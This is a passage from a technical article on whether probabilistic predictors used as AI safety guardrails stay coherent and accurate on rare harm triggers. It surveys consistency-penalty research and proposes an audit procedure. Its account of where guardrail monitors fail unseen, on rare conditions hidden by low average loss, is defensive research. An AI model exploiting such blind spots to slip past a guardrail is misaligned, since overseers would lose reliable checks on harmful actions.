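At α = 0.05 the logarithm is 3.0, so the last two terms each apply the 3/n rule. With c = 0.01 and 100,000 draws of each kind, the certificate is about 0.02, forty times the harm probability of 0.0005. More draws would barely lower the certificate, because nearly all of it comes from c.

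A much more useful version of the certificate covers only a chosen subset of objects, such as those in which R is true. With the same numbers, the model's probability of harm among triggered cases would be within 0.02 of the target's. However, this version requires 100,000 draws from the target given R, and there is seldom that much data on rare triggers.

### Two predictors with the same zero loss

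More sampling does not help with a question that the query distribution leaves out. Suppose two valves, A and B, are each open on half of all nights, independently, and a tank may overflow (O). The first predictor answers from a joint distribution in which the tank overflows with probability 0.99 when the valves are in the same position and 0.01 when they are in different positions. The second predictor swaps these two probabilities.

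| Query | First predictor | Second predictor |
|---|---|---|
| A open, B open or O, asked alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Any one of the three, given any other | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| O, given A open and B open | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The two predictors give identical answers to every query that mentions at most two of the three statements. If training samples only identities of that kind, both have a loss of exactly zero, and more sampling of them would not separate the two. Data that record only two of the three readings at a time also fit both equally well. Both valves are open on a quarter of nights, so the condition in the last row isn't rare either. The construction extends to any number of valves. If overflow depends on whether the number of open valves is even, both predictors give the same answer to every query that omits at least one valve.

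Sampling the three-statement identities would not distinguish the two predictors, because both are coherent; only data on all three readings could. Sampling these identities would, however, detect a third predictor that gives overflow a probability of 0.99 given that A is open, whether B is open or closed, but 0.5 given only that A is open. So even when the loss on two-statement identities is low, an unsampled answer may contradict the sampled ones, or agree with them and still be wrong.

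Such exact cancellation is unusual, but less exact cases are common. For example, two cleaning products can each be safe alone but give off toxic gas when mixed, and you learn little about the mixture by asking about each product separately.

Sampled answers sometimes do constrain an unsampled one. In any joint distribution the probability of R and H together cannot exceed the probability of H, so

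P(H | R) ≤ P(H) / P(R).

If the trigger has probability P(R) = 0.001 and harm has probability P(H) = 0.00006, the probability of harm given the trigger is at most P(H)/P(R) = 0.06. If P(H) is instead 0.001, the upper bound is 1, so the marginals don't restrict the conditional at all. The bound holds for the true probabilities, but the network's answer is guaranteed to satisfy it only if the network is coherent on that query. Any error in the two marginals also carries over to the bound.

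### Errors along a chain of conditionals

Safety arguments often multiply conditionals: the script runs, it reaches the backup server, it deletes the backups, nobody notices in time. Take statements x₁ to x_k and let rᵢ be the log residual of the chain-rule identity that adds xᵢ. When the rᵢ are added up, each intermediate joint probability appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign and cancels, which leaves

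ln [q(x₁) × q(x₂ | x₁) × … × q(x_k | x₁, …, x_{k−1})] − ln q(x₁, …, x_k) = r₂ + … + r_k.

With twenty residuals of 0.1 nats, the product and the directly stated joint probability would therefore differ by 2 nats, a factor of 7.4, if the residuals all had the same sign. If the signs were random, the typical difference would be about 0.45 nats, a factor of 1.6. Assuming random signs is optimistic for a network that tends to underrate long conjunctions.

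The average loss limits the total error a little more tightly than the separate limits on each step do when added together. If all twenty identities have mass 10⁻⁶ and L = 10⁻⁴, any one could be off by 10 nats, which would allow a total of 200. They can't all be off by that much at once, because the squares of the residuals can sum to at most 100. The residuals can therefore sum to at most √(20 × 100), or about 45 nats, but this bound is still too loose to be a useful guarantee.

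A limit on every residual gives a stronger guarantee. Lei and colleagues prove that if no single step of a GFlowNet has a log residual above c, the total variation distance is at most 1 − exp(−2nc) for paths of up to n steps. For c = 0.01 and n = 20, this bound is 0.33. If the limit of 0.01 applies to each complete path instead of each step, the bound is 0.02 regardless of path length.

Checking whole chains is thus much stronger evidence about end results, but weak evidence about the steps. *R² Flow* (2026), a paper on recursive self-improvement that uses GFlowNet-style balance conditions, explains alongside its own version of the additivity formula that intermediate flows can change while the end-to-end product stays the same. If a predictor's q(R) is ten times too low and its q(H | R) is ten times too high, their product is right, but an operator who asks only about the trigger gets a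 bad answer.

Two analyses of GFlowNets also find that errors near the start of the network tend to do more damage. *Analyzing GFlowNets* (2024) warned that an imbalance in a single edge may be "catastrophically propagated". In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (2025), da Silva, Alves and colleagues add an extra flow δ at one point in a perfectly balanced network and let it spread to everything downstream. If the total flow was F, the resulting total variation distance is at most δ / (F + δ), and it is close to that bound when the affected branch leads to only a small share of the target.

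By the formula, even a large relative error in the frequency of a rare trigger barely changes the overall distribution. Doubling the flow into a branch that carries half the total moves the distribution by between 0.17 and 0.33. If the branch carries only a thousandth of the total, doubling its flow moves the distribution by at most 0.001, even though every answer about that branch's frequency is then wrong by a factor of about two. Ranking errors by their effect on the overall distribution therefore puts rare triggers last.

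### Why learning theory stops at the average

In statistical learning theory, uniform convergence means that, with enough samples, the average loss on the sample is close to the true average loss for all the networks that training might select at once. This rules out a network with a low average loss on its training draws but a high true average loss. The convergence is uniform across networks, not queries, so it adds no limit on the loss for individual queries.

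Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, extend the theory to training under explicit requirements. Some of their requirements apply on average, and the learned predictor meets those to within ε. Others apply to each input, and the predictor meets those on a set of inputs with probability at least 1 − ε. The number of samples they ask for grows as

(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

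where d measures the capacity of the class of predictors and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Even the requirements on individual inputs thus come with an exempt set of mass ε. Shrinking it to 10⁻⁶ takes a multiple of 10¹² samples. Three million fresh draws suffice for a single finished predictor, because the test then doesn't have to cover all the networks that training could have chosen.

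Chamon and Ribeiro warn that when a developer adds a requirement to the loss as a weighted penalty, the classical guarantees apply to the combined loss and don't ensure that the predictor meets the requirement. The developer can partly address this by reporting the penalty separately on fresh draws, which restores the bounds above but does not improve them.

*Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training can enforce the requirement at every point instead, and shows that uniform convergence is not enough. In its example, a learner picks a number θ as close to 1 as possible, subject to θ ≤ x for every x that can occur between 0 and 1. The right answer is 0, since x can come arbitrarily close to 0, but a learner that sees only samples picks the smallest x it has seen. If x is uniform, ten million samples bring the answer within about 3 × 10⁻⁷ of zero, with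 95 percent confidence. If the values near zero that determine the answer are extremely rare, with the chance of falling below x shrinking like exp(−1/x), the 95 percent bound is about 0.07, and a thousandfold increase in samples lowers it by only a third.

Boero and colleagues' training method gives each sampled point a weight, which grows where the requirement is hard to meet. In the ideal problem, the weight at a point equals how strongly the best solution depends on the requirement there, divided by the probability of sampling that point. They cap the weights to make learning from samples reliable, and they prove that this is equivalent to allowing violations but penalizing them, which tends to confine violations to a few points. Capping is sensible for most applications, and it reduced the largest losses in their experiments on sorting coding tasks. It is less suitable for rare harms,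 because the cap takes effect at points that matter a great deal but seldom appear.

### A parallel in physics-informed networks

Engineers met the same difficulty when they began solving differential equations with neural networks. A physics-informed neural network represents a candidate solution. Training samples points in space and time, measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation at each point (the residual), and minimizes the average squared residual. An exact solution has zero loss, as a coherent predictor does, but in practice training stops at a small positive loss.

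Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, asked whether a small loss means a small error for the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, whose solution gives the lowest achievable cost in a control problem. They proved that in any dimension from eight upward, there is an equation of this type for which some function meets the boundary condition exactly and has an arbitrarily small average squared residual, yet lies arbitrarily far from the true solution. For a broad range of these equations, a small loss does imply a small error if the residuals are raised to a high enough power before averaging, and the necessary power grows with the dimension. They therefore trained the network to reduce its largest residual. Each round of training searches for the points where the network violates the equation most, then reduces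 the residuals there. In their experiments, this gave much more accurate solutions than the usual loss.

The analogy is limited because residuals of a differential equation involve derivatives, which chain-rule residuals don't, and because the theorem shows only that bad functions with small loss exist, not that training finds them. The remedy still applies in principle, since the result of Lei and colleagues for GFlowNets also turns a bound on the largest residual into a bound on the error. But a search for the largest residual guarantees such a bound only if it finds the maximum.

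Training can also fail in a more ordinary way, when a network fits the sampled points but its derivatives explode. Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023) construct such cases in *On the convergence of PINNs* and show that the loss on the sample is then no guide to the true average. A penalty on the size of the weights prevents this. Convergence to the actual solution requires a further penalty on roughness, which they prove works for linear equations. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) describes the general choice as either restricting attention to equations in which a large error always produces a large average residual, or adding a regularization term that ensures it does. Chain-rule penalties with unsampled identities fall outside the first group, as the two valve predictors show.

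### Smoothness, capacity and architecture

Smoothness is the most natural extra assumption for a predictor too. Suppose the residual changes by at most K per unit of distance between queries, and every query lies within distance s of a sampled one whose residual is at most c. Then every residual is at most c + K × s, including those of identities with zero mass. Both conditions are hard to meet.

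Covering a high-dimensional space takes a huge number of samples. Dividing a 20-dimensional cube into cells a tenth as wide as the cube gives 10²⁰ cells, each of which needs a sample. K is also a problem, because "the valve is stuck" and "the valve is not stuck" differ by one word but need very different answers. A useful predictor's answers must change quickly between them, so any K derived from the smoothness of those answers will be large. One can choose a distance that reflects meaning instead of wording, but must then show that the network's answers are smooth in that distance, including for rare conditions.

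Limited capacity does not ensure accuracy on unsampled queries. A network with far fewer parameters than there are queries cannot store a separate answer to each, which might make it treat unsampled queries like sampled ones, but even a small network can represent a narrow spike that is zero at every sampled point. *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable* (Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2022) studies a case where the unknown function is itself a small network with bounded weights, and the learner knows the architecture and can choose each sample point after seeing the earlier ones. Accuracy on average then needs a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the input dimension, but accuracy at every input needs exponentially many. With 15 inputs, seven layers, weights bounded by 2 and a permitted error of 1/1024, the paper's formula gives at least 10¹⁶⁰ samples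 for accuracy at every input.

In their small practical example, a network trained on 1,000 evenly distributed samples of a wavy curve had an average error of 0.0028 but a largest error of 0.19, about 70 times as large, even though it had only one input variable.

These worst-case results show that limited size does not by itself guarantee accuracy everywhere, though a particular network may generalize far better. Berner and colleagues also point out that further knowledge of the function can make such accuracy possible. For example, m samples determine a polynomial in one variable everywhere if its degree is below m. Anyone who relies on such knowledge for a predictor has to say what it is.

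Limited capacity can even make errors on rare queries worse. Da Silva and colleagues (2025) prove that GFlowNets built on standard graph neural networks cannot represent some target distributions, because the networks cannot distinguish certain graphs. Some imbalance is then unavoidable, and training will tend to leave it where it adds least to the loss. A residual of 1 nat on an identity of mass 0.01 adds 0.01 to the loss, while a residual of 10 nats on an identity of mass 10⁻⁶ adds only 0.0001.

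Architecture is the most promising assumption, because an identity that the network satisfies by construction holds for every query, whatever the query distribution. The conditional network of Liu and colleagues outputs probabilities that sum to one for any input, but its architecture does not guarantee their chain-rule identity. Their proof that two-stage training solves the original maximum-likelihood problem requires this identity to hold for every object, order and step, but training can only encourage that.

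### Young's theorem on conditional neural processes

Conditional neural processes have a bound on incoherence that holds for all queries and does not depend on the training loss. These models predict the value of an unknown function at a new input from a context, a set of n observed input–output pairs. An encoder turns each pair into a vector, the network averages the vectors, and a decoder turns the average into a normal distribution for the new value. Given a context, the model predicts different targets independently, so the marginals of its joint predictions always match its predictions for single targets. Independence also implies that learning one target's value should not change the prediction for another. But adding that value to the context and running the network again does change the prediction, which contradicts the model's joint distribution.

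Young (2026), in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, measures this contradiction as the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the extra observation. The new observation changes the average vector by only 1/(n + 1) of the difference between the observation's own vector and the old average. For a linear decoder with constant standard deviation σ, this gives

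gap ≤ 2 B_W² B_h² / (σ² (n + 1)²),

where B_h limits the length of the encoded vectors and B_W the size of the decoder's weights. The gap therefore shrinks as 1/n². Young proves the same rate for smooth nonlinear decoders whose standard deviation stays above a fixed minimum, and shows by construction that no better rate is possible. With all three constants equal to 1, the limit is 0.5 nats for a context of one observation, 0.02 for nine and 0.0002 for a hundred. In simulations with random contexts the gaps were well below the limit. A very steep decoder keeps the 1/n² rate but has so large a constant that the bound says little for small contexts.

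The worst case is a "maximally surprising" observation, in which every pair in the context points one way and the new pair points the other, and it is worse when the context is small. A question about a rare condition often has both features, since the condition differs from everything else in the context and few earlier cases resemble it.

Young also remarks that the gap includes useful updating. A model with a gap of zero would ignore new evidence entirely, whereas even a fully coherent model, such as a Gaussian process, changes its predictions when it learns something. In the linear case the gap is exactly half the squared shift in the prediction, measured in standard deviations, so the gap is small exactly when the update is small. With a hundred observations and all constants equal to 1, even the most surprising new observation moves the prediction by at most 0.02 standard deviations.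 Suppose ninety-nine routine readings and one failed-supervision alarm should raise the estimated harm sharply. A network that averages them with these constants cannot raise its estimate that much, yet its gap will be small. Larger weights would let it respond, but the bound grows with their square. It is an open question whether a similar bound holds for attention, the mechanism language models use to combine their context.

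## Evidence on transfer to queries the penalty did not sample

A network can generalize well to identities that training never sampled, but a low loss does not guarantee that it will. The evidence on consistency training comes from fine-tuned language models and from networks that infer the hidden parameters of scientific models, and both show transfer. Neither has been tested on the case that matters most for safety, in which the network must learn the consequences of a rare condition from a handful of examples.

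### Reasons to expect transfer, and reasons to doubt it

Every query passes through the same weights, so a correction for one query changes the answers to others. It may be easier for a network to represent how two statements are related, and compute the answers from that, than to memorize millions of pairs. The same computation would then work for unsampled pairs. Language should also help corrections transfer, because new questions usually rearrange familiar words.

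Bengio and colleagues make a more specific argument for Scientist AI, which they call semantic anchoring. Most of the predictor's training data record that somebody claimed something, such as "the shift log states that the relief valve is stuck". Users will ask whether the valve *is* stuck, which may never appear in the data as a plain fact. During training, a companion network called the Explainer has to propose "the relief valve is stuck" as a possible explanation of the log entry, and the predictor has to assign it a probability. The same statement must also help explain pressure readings, a repair invoice, a paraphrase in an email and a translation of the manual. A network that gave the words a different meaning in one kind of query would have to store that second meaning and so explain the data less compactly. Training should therefore favour a single shared meaning.

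This argument is least convincing for rare conditions, because the pressure toward a shared meaning is weakest where few records bear on a statement. Bengio and colleagues reply that the predictor should be more uncertain in such cases, which would make a guardrail more cautious, but they assume this about the predictor and do not derive it from the loss. Even a shared meaning does not determine the probabilities. Someone can know exactly what "valve A is open" and "valve B is open" mean without knowing whether the tank overflows when both are open.

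Bengio and colleagues treat anchoring as a premise to test, for example by checking that paraphrases and translations get the same answer and that the predictor respects contradiction and entailment. Their accuracy argument assumes that the predictor converges to the posterior on all but a vanishing share of deployment queries, and they accept that after finite training it may still be overconfident on some infrequent queries. Their safety argument does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, but a single such mistake about a rare trigger can mislead a guardrail.

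The sceptical view is that training rewards anything that lowers the sampled residuals, including shortcuts. A network might satisfy the negation rule by reacting to the phrase "it is not the case that", and then fail on "it is false that". It might push every answer toward 0 or 1, which satisfies many identities at once but makes the probabilities useless. Because queries share weights, a change that fixes a sampled query may also make an unsampled one less coherent.

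### Training language models against a bettor

Dragonevskiy ran experiments that bear on each of these worries, using Arbitra, a method of fine-tuning for logical consistency. Related work by Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024) ties the loss to a fixed set of facts and rules. Arbitra instead adds a trader that bets against the model's stated probabilities, and the model's loss includes the trader's guaranteed profit.

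A formula gives the trader's best bet for each of the two identities in the main experiments. If a model assigns 0.7 to a statement and 0.5 to its negation, the trader sells half a unit of each and makes 0.1 whether or not the statement is true. In general, the profit is |p + p′ − 1| / 2 for a statement and its negation, and |p − p′| / 2 for one statement presented in two formats. These are additive residuals, and every query is for the probability of a single statement, so none of the experiments tests a conditional probability.

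Before any training, Dragonevskiy tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and SmolLM3, which has 3 billion. Median exploitability was at most 0.024, below the 0.05 threshold Dragonevskiy had set in advance for abandoning the project. But there were large contradictions between formats. When the smallest model answered the same question in Russian (yes or no) and in English (true or false), the trader's profit averaged 0.15 per unit staked. Since the profit is half the gap, the two answers differed by 30 percentage points on average.

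At 7 billion parameters, the average gap was 13 points, and the contradictions were worst where the model seemed least certain of the facts. On a scale with a maximum of 0.5, median exploitability was zero for questions about capitals, 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. This suggests that predictions about rare harms may also be contradictory, since a model is likely to have learned little about them.

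### What transferred in the smallest model

In the first training experiment, Dragonevskiy fine-tuned the smallest model for 1,000 steps in four runs with different random seeds. Four control runs used the same batches but trained only on facts. The penalty sampled negation pairs and cross-format pairs, and the tests used statements that did not appear in training.

Dragonevskiy predicted that coherence would carry over to new statements under those two rules, but not to rules that link three statements, such as transitivity (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C). Coherence on pairs of statements does not guarantee coherence on triples. For example, a model can give 0.9 to "A is higher than B", 0.9 to "B is higher than C" and 0.1 to "A is higher than C", even though its probabilities for each statement and its negation sum to 1. The first two answers require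 the third to be at least 0.8, and a bettor can exploit the gap to make 0.23 per unit staked.

On new statements, median negation exploitability averaged 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 in the control runs. The 0.003 average includes the two runs that collapsed into uninformative answers. A healthy run, which got 86 percent of new facts right, had a negation exploitability of 0.006, slightly less coherent by this measure than the average for the penalized runs.

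The second experiment added the Brier anchor and used ten runs per group. Dragonevskiy later trained a group with the anchor but no penalty, to separate the anchor's effect from the penalty's. All rows except the last show exploitability, as a median for negation and a mean for the other two.

| Test on new statements | Before training | Facts only | Facts and anchor | Facts, anchor and penalty |
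|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Russian against English | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Transitivity (never penalized) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | not given | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on facts | 55% | 83% | not given | 85% |

The anchor alone reduced negation errors by a factor of 2.4, and the penalty reduced them by a further factor of about 80. Only the penalty narrowed the gap between languages. So the penalty's effect transfers to new statements under a rule it samples, without loss of accuracy.

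The remaining errors are large compared with a harm threshold. A mean profit of 0.041 means that the Russian and English answers to the same question differ by 8 percentage points on average. The probabilities in a typical negation pair sum to about 0.003 more or less than 1, an error thirty times the guardrail's threshold of 1 in 10,000.

Transitivity improved in all ten runs, contrary to Dragonevskiy's prediction. Fine-tuning on facts alone had made transitivity more than five times worse, but the penalty prevented this and reduced exploitability below its starting value. Dragonevskiy concludes that transfer depends on shared vocabulary, so penalizing simple contradictions about "higher than" also protects more complex inferences with the same term.

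However, the untrained model was already almost perfectly transitive on these tests, so there was little to correct. Dragonevskiy also points out that a model with unfounded confidence can satisfy transitivity trivially. The result therefore does not show that a penalty can remove a large violation of an unsampled identity, such as the 0.23 violation in the example.

Conjunction is a better test in this respect, because the untrained model had an exploitability of 0.070 on it. In the first experiment, the control runs ended at 0.118 ± 0.013 and the penalized runs at 0.069 ± 0.026. Dragonevskiy counts this as no movement beyond noise, as predicted. But the two ranges do not overlap, so the penalty may have protected conjunction from the damage done by fine-tuning on facts. It did not reduce the original violation. This is the more informative of the two results for anyone hoping that a penalty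 on a few simple rules will also reduce violations of all the others.

### New wording, larger models and false confidence

To test whether Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, had merely learned to react to a phrase, Dragonevskiy replaced the Russian for "it is not the case that" with the Russian for "it is false that", which no training example had used. With the new phrase, median exploitability was 0.0052 in the penalized runs and 0.126 in the control runs. With the trained phrase, the penalized runs had a median of 0.0000076. Most of the improvement therefore carried over to the new phrase, although the remaining error was nearly 700 times as large. The test was narrow because it used only one substitute phrase, and all its statements came from the same families of templates as the training statements. Dragonevskiy did not test free text.

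In the Phi runs with the trained phrase, the penalty brought median negation exploitability almost to zero, but the mean fell only from 0.221 to 0.076. If at least half of the pairs contribute almost nothing, the rest must average about 0.15 or more. An exploitability of 0.15 means that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 0.3 more or less than 1. A substantial minority of new statements therefore kept serious contradictions, even under a rule that training sampled constantly. Someone asking about a particular rare harm would need to know whether it is in that minority.

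Penalty training also worked on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, though less reliably. Negation exploitability fell from 0.118 to zero, and the cross-format profit fell from 0.059 to 0.030. One of the four runs collapsed, and its accuracy on facts was 51 percent. In a small follow-up, Dragonevskiy either halved the penalty weight or strengthened the anchor, and none of the four new runs collapsed.

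At this size, near-certain answers can also be mistaken for coherent ones. Dragonevskiy found that, for every type of statement, about nine in ten of the untrained model's answers were below roughly 5 percent or above roughly 95 percent. A model that gives 99 percent to a statement and 1 percent to its negation passes the negation check whether or not it knows anything about the subject. Asked about a rare harm, such a model might return a confident "no" that contradicts none of its other answers. This is not inevitable, since SmolLM3 was much more confident about real facts than about fictional ones.

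In a further experiment, Dragonevskiy tested whether a small network acting as the trader could learn which bets to make. The network divided its stake among four genuine betting opportunities and four decoys that looked similar but could never guarantee a profit. It received only the prices and surface features such as shared words, and it learned to put 75 percent of its stake on the genuine bets. The model trained against it was about as coherent as one trained against the exact formula, but less accurate on chains of transitive reasoning (74 percent compared with 91). A learned trader might one day find violations that no designer listed, but this one only had to choose from a list, so it is unknown whether it could find a contradiction about a trigger that nobody had thought of.

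### Answers about data unlike the simulations

These language-model experiments provide no evidence on conditional queries, but research on amortized Bayesian inference does. A scientist simulates many data sets from a model with known parameters and trains a network to map a data set x to a probability distribution over the parameters θ. This distribution is conditional on x, so giving the network a data set unlike any in training amounts to an unsampled conditional query.

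Schmitt, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Self-Consistency for Data-Efficient Amortized Bayesian Inference*, introduced the variance penalty that Mishra and colleagues use. They rearranged Bayes' rule into

p(x) = p(θ) × p(x | θ) / p(θ | x).

The left side does not depend on θ, so the right side must be the same for every θ. In the chemical plant, x is a leak and θ is the state of the valve. With the correct q(V | L) = 0.6, the right side is 0.02 × 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.01 for a stuck valve and 0.004 / 0.4 = 0.01 for a working valve. If the network outputs 0.3 instead, the two results are 0.02 and 0.0057, and the penalty is the variance of their logarithms.

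Schmitt and colleagues applied the penalty to simulated data, mainly to get accurate answers from fewer simulations. They recommend setting its weight to zero at first, because the penalty samples θ from the network's own posterior, which is "spectacularly bad" early in training.

Mishra and colleagues then applied the penalty to data from outside the simulations. In their simplest test, a network inferred ten unknown numbers, each with a standard normal prior, from one noisy observation of each. It trained on 1,024 simulated examples, and the penalty used another 32 data sets whose values were centred at 3. The test data were centred at points from 0 to 11.

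Without the penalty, the network failed on test data centred at 2 or beyond, where its distributions shrank to a point, so shared weights alone were not enough for it to generalise that far. With the penalty, its answers stayed almost perfect well beyond 3, and as few as four extra data sets clearly improved performance.

This is the most impressive transfer in any of these studies, but the task made transfer unusually easy because the correct posterior mean is always half the observed value and the correct variance is always 0.5. A network that has learned to halve its input at 0 and at 3 will probably also be right at 11. The probability of harm under an unfamiliar combination of circumstances may not follow such a simple rule.

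The training also used the exact formula for p(x | θ), which gave the penalty a fixed reference. When a second network had to learn p(x | θ), Mishra and colleagues still saw an improvement, but the errors were larger, especially in the network's uncertainty estimates. A predictor of real-world harms would usually have to learn p(x | θ) too, since nobody has a formula for how likely a shift log is given each possible fault.

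Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2025) reported similar limits in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency*. When the penalty used data centred at 5, estimates at 8 had only a small error. In a second test, the penalty used data shifted by 3 from what the candidate models expected, and estimates for data shifted by 6 remained biased after training. With a learned likelihood p(x | θ), the penalty did not consistently improve results.

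In the second test, Kucharský and colleagues compared four methods for inferring which of two models had produced the data. The penalty helped the two methods that first infer the parameters and then calculate how well each model explains the data. The other two, one of which directly estimates the evidence for each model and the other the models' probabilities, were inaccurate on shifted data with or without the penalty. The network that directly estimates the models' probabilities is the closest of the four to a predictor that outputs q(y | x) directly, so its failure is discouraging for such predictors.

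### A closer look at the unsampled countries

Results on real data are less favourable than those from the normal model. Mishra and colleagues analysed air traffic from fifteen European countries to the United States, applying the penalty to data from four, eight or all fifteen countries. They report errors averaged over all fifteen, so the results for the eight-country penalty combine errors on the eight countries it sampled with errors on the seven it did not.

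If the eight sampled countries ended up as accurate, on average, as the countries did when the penalty covered all fifteen, the rest of the error must come from the seven unsampled countries. This assumption gives a rough estimate of each group's error. The table uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the network's distribution is from that of a slow but reliable method.

| Parameter | No penalty, all 15 | Penalty on 8, all 15 | Penalty on 15, all 15 | Implied for the 7 unsampled |
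|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.006 | 0.068 |
| Effect of previous year | 0.161 | 0.054 | 0.009 | 0.105 |
| Effect of household debt | 0.154 | 0.068 | 0.014 | 0.130 |
| Effect of GDP per head | 0.119 | 0.064 | 0.013 | 0.122 |
| Noise level | 0.304 | 0.170 | 0.011 | 0.352 |

By this estimate, the unsampled countries improved by about a third on the effect of the previous year, slightly on the intercept and household debt, and not at all on the last two parameters. The sampled countries improved about tenfold or more. The estimate is uncertain because the standard errors are large and the seven unsampled countries may have been harder to begin with. Still, most of the improvement in the reported averages seems to come from the sampled countries.

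An average can also hide a single bad case. For the effect of the previous year, the network trained with eight countries agreed closely with the slow method for all but one country. A user asking about that country would have received a poor answer, even though the network's overall results looked good.

Mishra and colleagues also tested a model of nerve cells, and the penalty reduced bias on almost all of 1,000 test data sets. Those data sets lay outside the simulations but mostly within the range of parameters used to produce the penalty's data. Because they were new cases of a kind the penalty had sampled, they provide little evidence about other kinds.

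### Forgetting

Transfer can also be negative. In *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026) applied the self-consistency penalty to one data set after another, then tested the network on all of them.

In the first of three experiments, the network fitted regression models to ten data sets in turn. By the end, its answers on these data sets were worse than those of a network trained without the penalty. The second experiment used the fifteen countries from the air traffic study, one at a time, and again the network lost much of its accuracy on earlier ones. The third used psychological experiments with similar reaction times and error rates, and the network forgot little. Mishra and colleagues suggest that forgetting depends on how much the data sets differ.

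The network stayed accurate on the whole series if training kept returning to a small sample of earlier data, such as one tenth of each earlier data set in the first experiment. These runs had dropped the original loss on simulated data after the first stage, so it no longer helped preserve the older answers. A predictor that keeps this loss throughout training may forget less.

For a rarely queried conditional, the timing of the samples matters as well as their number. If a developer samples queries about stuck valves heavily in the first week of training and then moves on to other topics, later updates may undo the penalty's correction even though the total number of samples is high.

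### The test that is missing

The studies held out very different things, and "works on held-out data" could describe any row of this table.

| Held out from the penalty | Study | Conditional queries? | Improbable conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statements, same rule and wording | Dragonevskiy | No | No |
| New wording of a sampled rule | Dragonevskiy | No | No |
| New type of identity | Dragonevskiy | No | No |
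| New countries | Mishra and colleagues | Yes | Not chosen for rarity |
| Data further out than the penalty's own | Mishra and colleagues; Kucharský and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with the best results where a formula was known |

The tests on data centred at 11 covered a rare condition, since such data are extremely improbable under the simulator, but the known formula still held there and the network only had to apply it. None of these studies tested a rare condition whose consequences the network had to learn from a few examples, which is the usual situation with rare harms. The studies also didn't test whether applying a consistency penalty to some conditional probabilities between statements in ordinary language makes others coherent.

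A small version of the missing experiment would need few resources. It could use twenty yes-or-no statements, such as "the relief valve is stuck", with a specified joint distribution over their roughly one million combinations, so that a table supplies every correct answer. It would test 800 conditions, each fixing three of the statements. Half would hold in about one case in ten, and the other half in about one case in ten thousand. The penalty would sample 200 conditions from each half, and the experiment would withhold the other 200 in each half. Withholding a condition means excluding every identity that contains its three statements, since training would otherwise sample it indirectly.

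The anchor data could be 100,000 random cases, in which each rare condition appears about ten times. One group of networks would train on the anchor data alone and another on the anchor data and the penalty, with at least ten runs in each group because some may collapse. If the penalty lowers log residuals on the rare, withheld conditions, coherence transfers to them. If it also brings the answers closer to the table, accuracy transfers too. The common, withheld conditions would show whether any failure comes from the lack of penalty sampling or from the lack of data.

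Some of the rare conditions should behave like similar common ones, and others should break the pattern, as when two safe cleaning products become toxic when mixed. If they all followed the pattern, a network could get every answer right by analogy. The results should include the worst errors and the share of answers that are wrong by more than a factor of two, since the failures in the studies above did not show up in averages or medians. Even if none of the 200 rare, withheld conditions failed, the failure rate among similar conditions could be as high as 1.5 percent at 95 percent confidence.

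## Auditing the conditionals that matter for harm

No published experiment shows whether a consistency penalty carries over to rare conditions with little data, so anyone who receives a predictor has to test it on the questions that matter. If the auditor can name a question, testing it takes only a few calls to the predictor. One call returns q(H | R), however rarely training sampled it, and the others return the answers that should agree with it. It is harder to find contradictions in contexts and triggers that nobody has listed.

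### The procedure

One example is a guardrail that evaluates maintenance scripts. The harm H is permanent data loss, and the rare trigger R is that the script reaches the backup server. The predictor gives the same four probabilities as in the earlier guardrail example: q(R) = 0.001, q(H | R) = 0.5, q(H | not R) = 0.00001 and q(H) = 0.00006.

1. List the harm and the events that could lead to it, working backwards. Here the script reaches the backup server, it deletes the backups, and nobody notices in time.
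2. Write down the identities that link these events, such as the chain rule for R and H, and the rule that q(H) must equal the total over R and not R.
3. Choose a test distribution that gives these identities most of the weight. Run each one for many scripts, servers and operators, and keep a smaller share of draws from the training distribution to compare with the developer's figure.
4. Fix a tolerance for the log residuals before seeing any answers.
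5. Put every query in a separate session, in the form the deployed guardrail will use, and repeat some of them in other words.
6. Report the largest residual and the query that produced it, the share of residuals above the tolerance in each group of queries, and the average.

A language model can help with the first two steps. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used one to add to each forecasting question its complement, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of narrower and broader versions. For data loss, the chain might run from "loses everything" through "loses more than a day's work" to "loses any data". The auditor still has to add the conditional questions and check every relation. If two supposedly exclusive alternatives can both happen, even a coherent predictor will fail the test.

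The auditor should set the tolerance for incoherence according to the decision the probabilities inform. If the real limit on harm is 1 in 10,000 and the guardrail blocks at 1 in 30,000, the safety margin is a factor of three, or 1.1 nats, and it has to cover every source of error. A test for exact coherence would be almost useless to the auditor, because nearly every case fails. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked directly estimated conditionals against four coherence inequalities with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, and no combination of model and subject satisfied all four on more than 0.206 percent of pairs.

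The auditor reports the largest residual because the average can hide it. If 999 identities have residuals of 0.01 nats and the guardrail's identity has a residual of 2.1, the root-mean-square residual is about 0.07, which looks like a typical disagreement of 7 percent.

### Separating contradictions from sensitivity to wording

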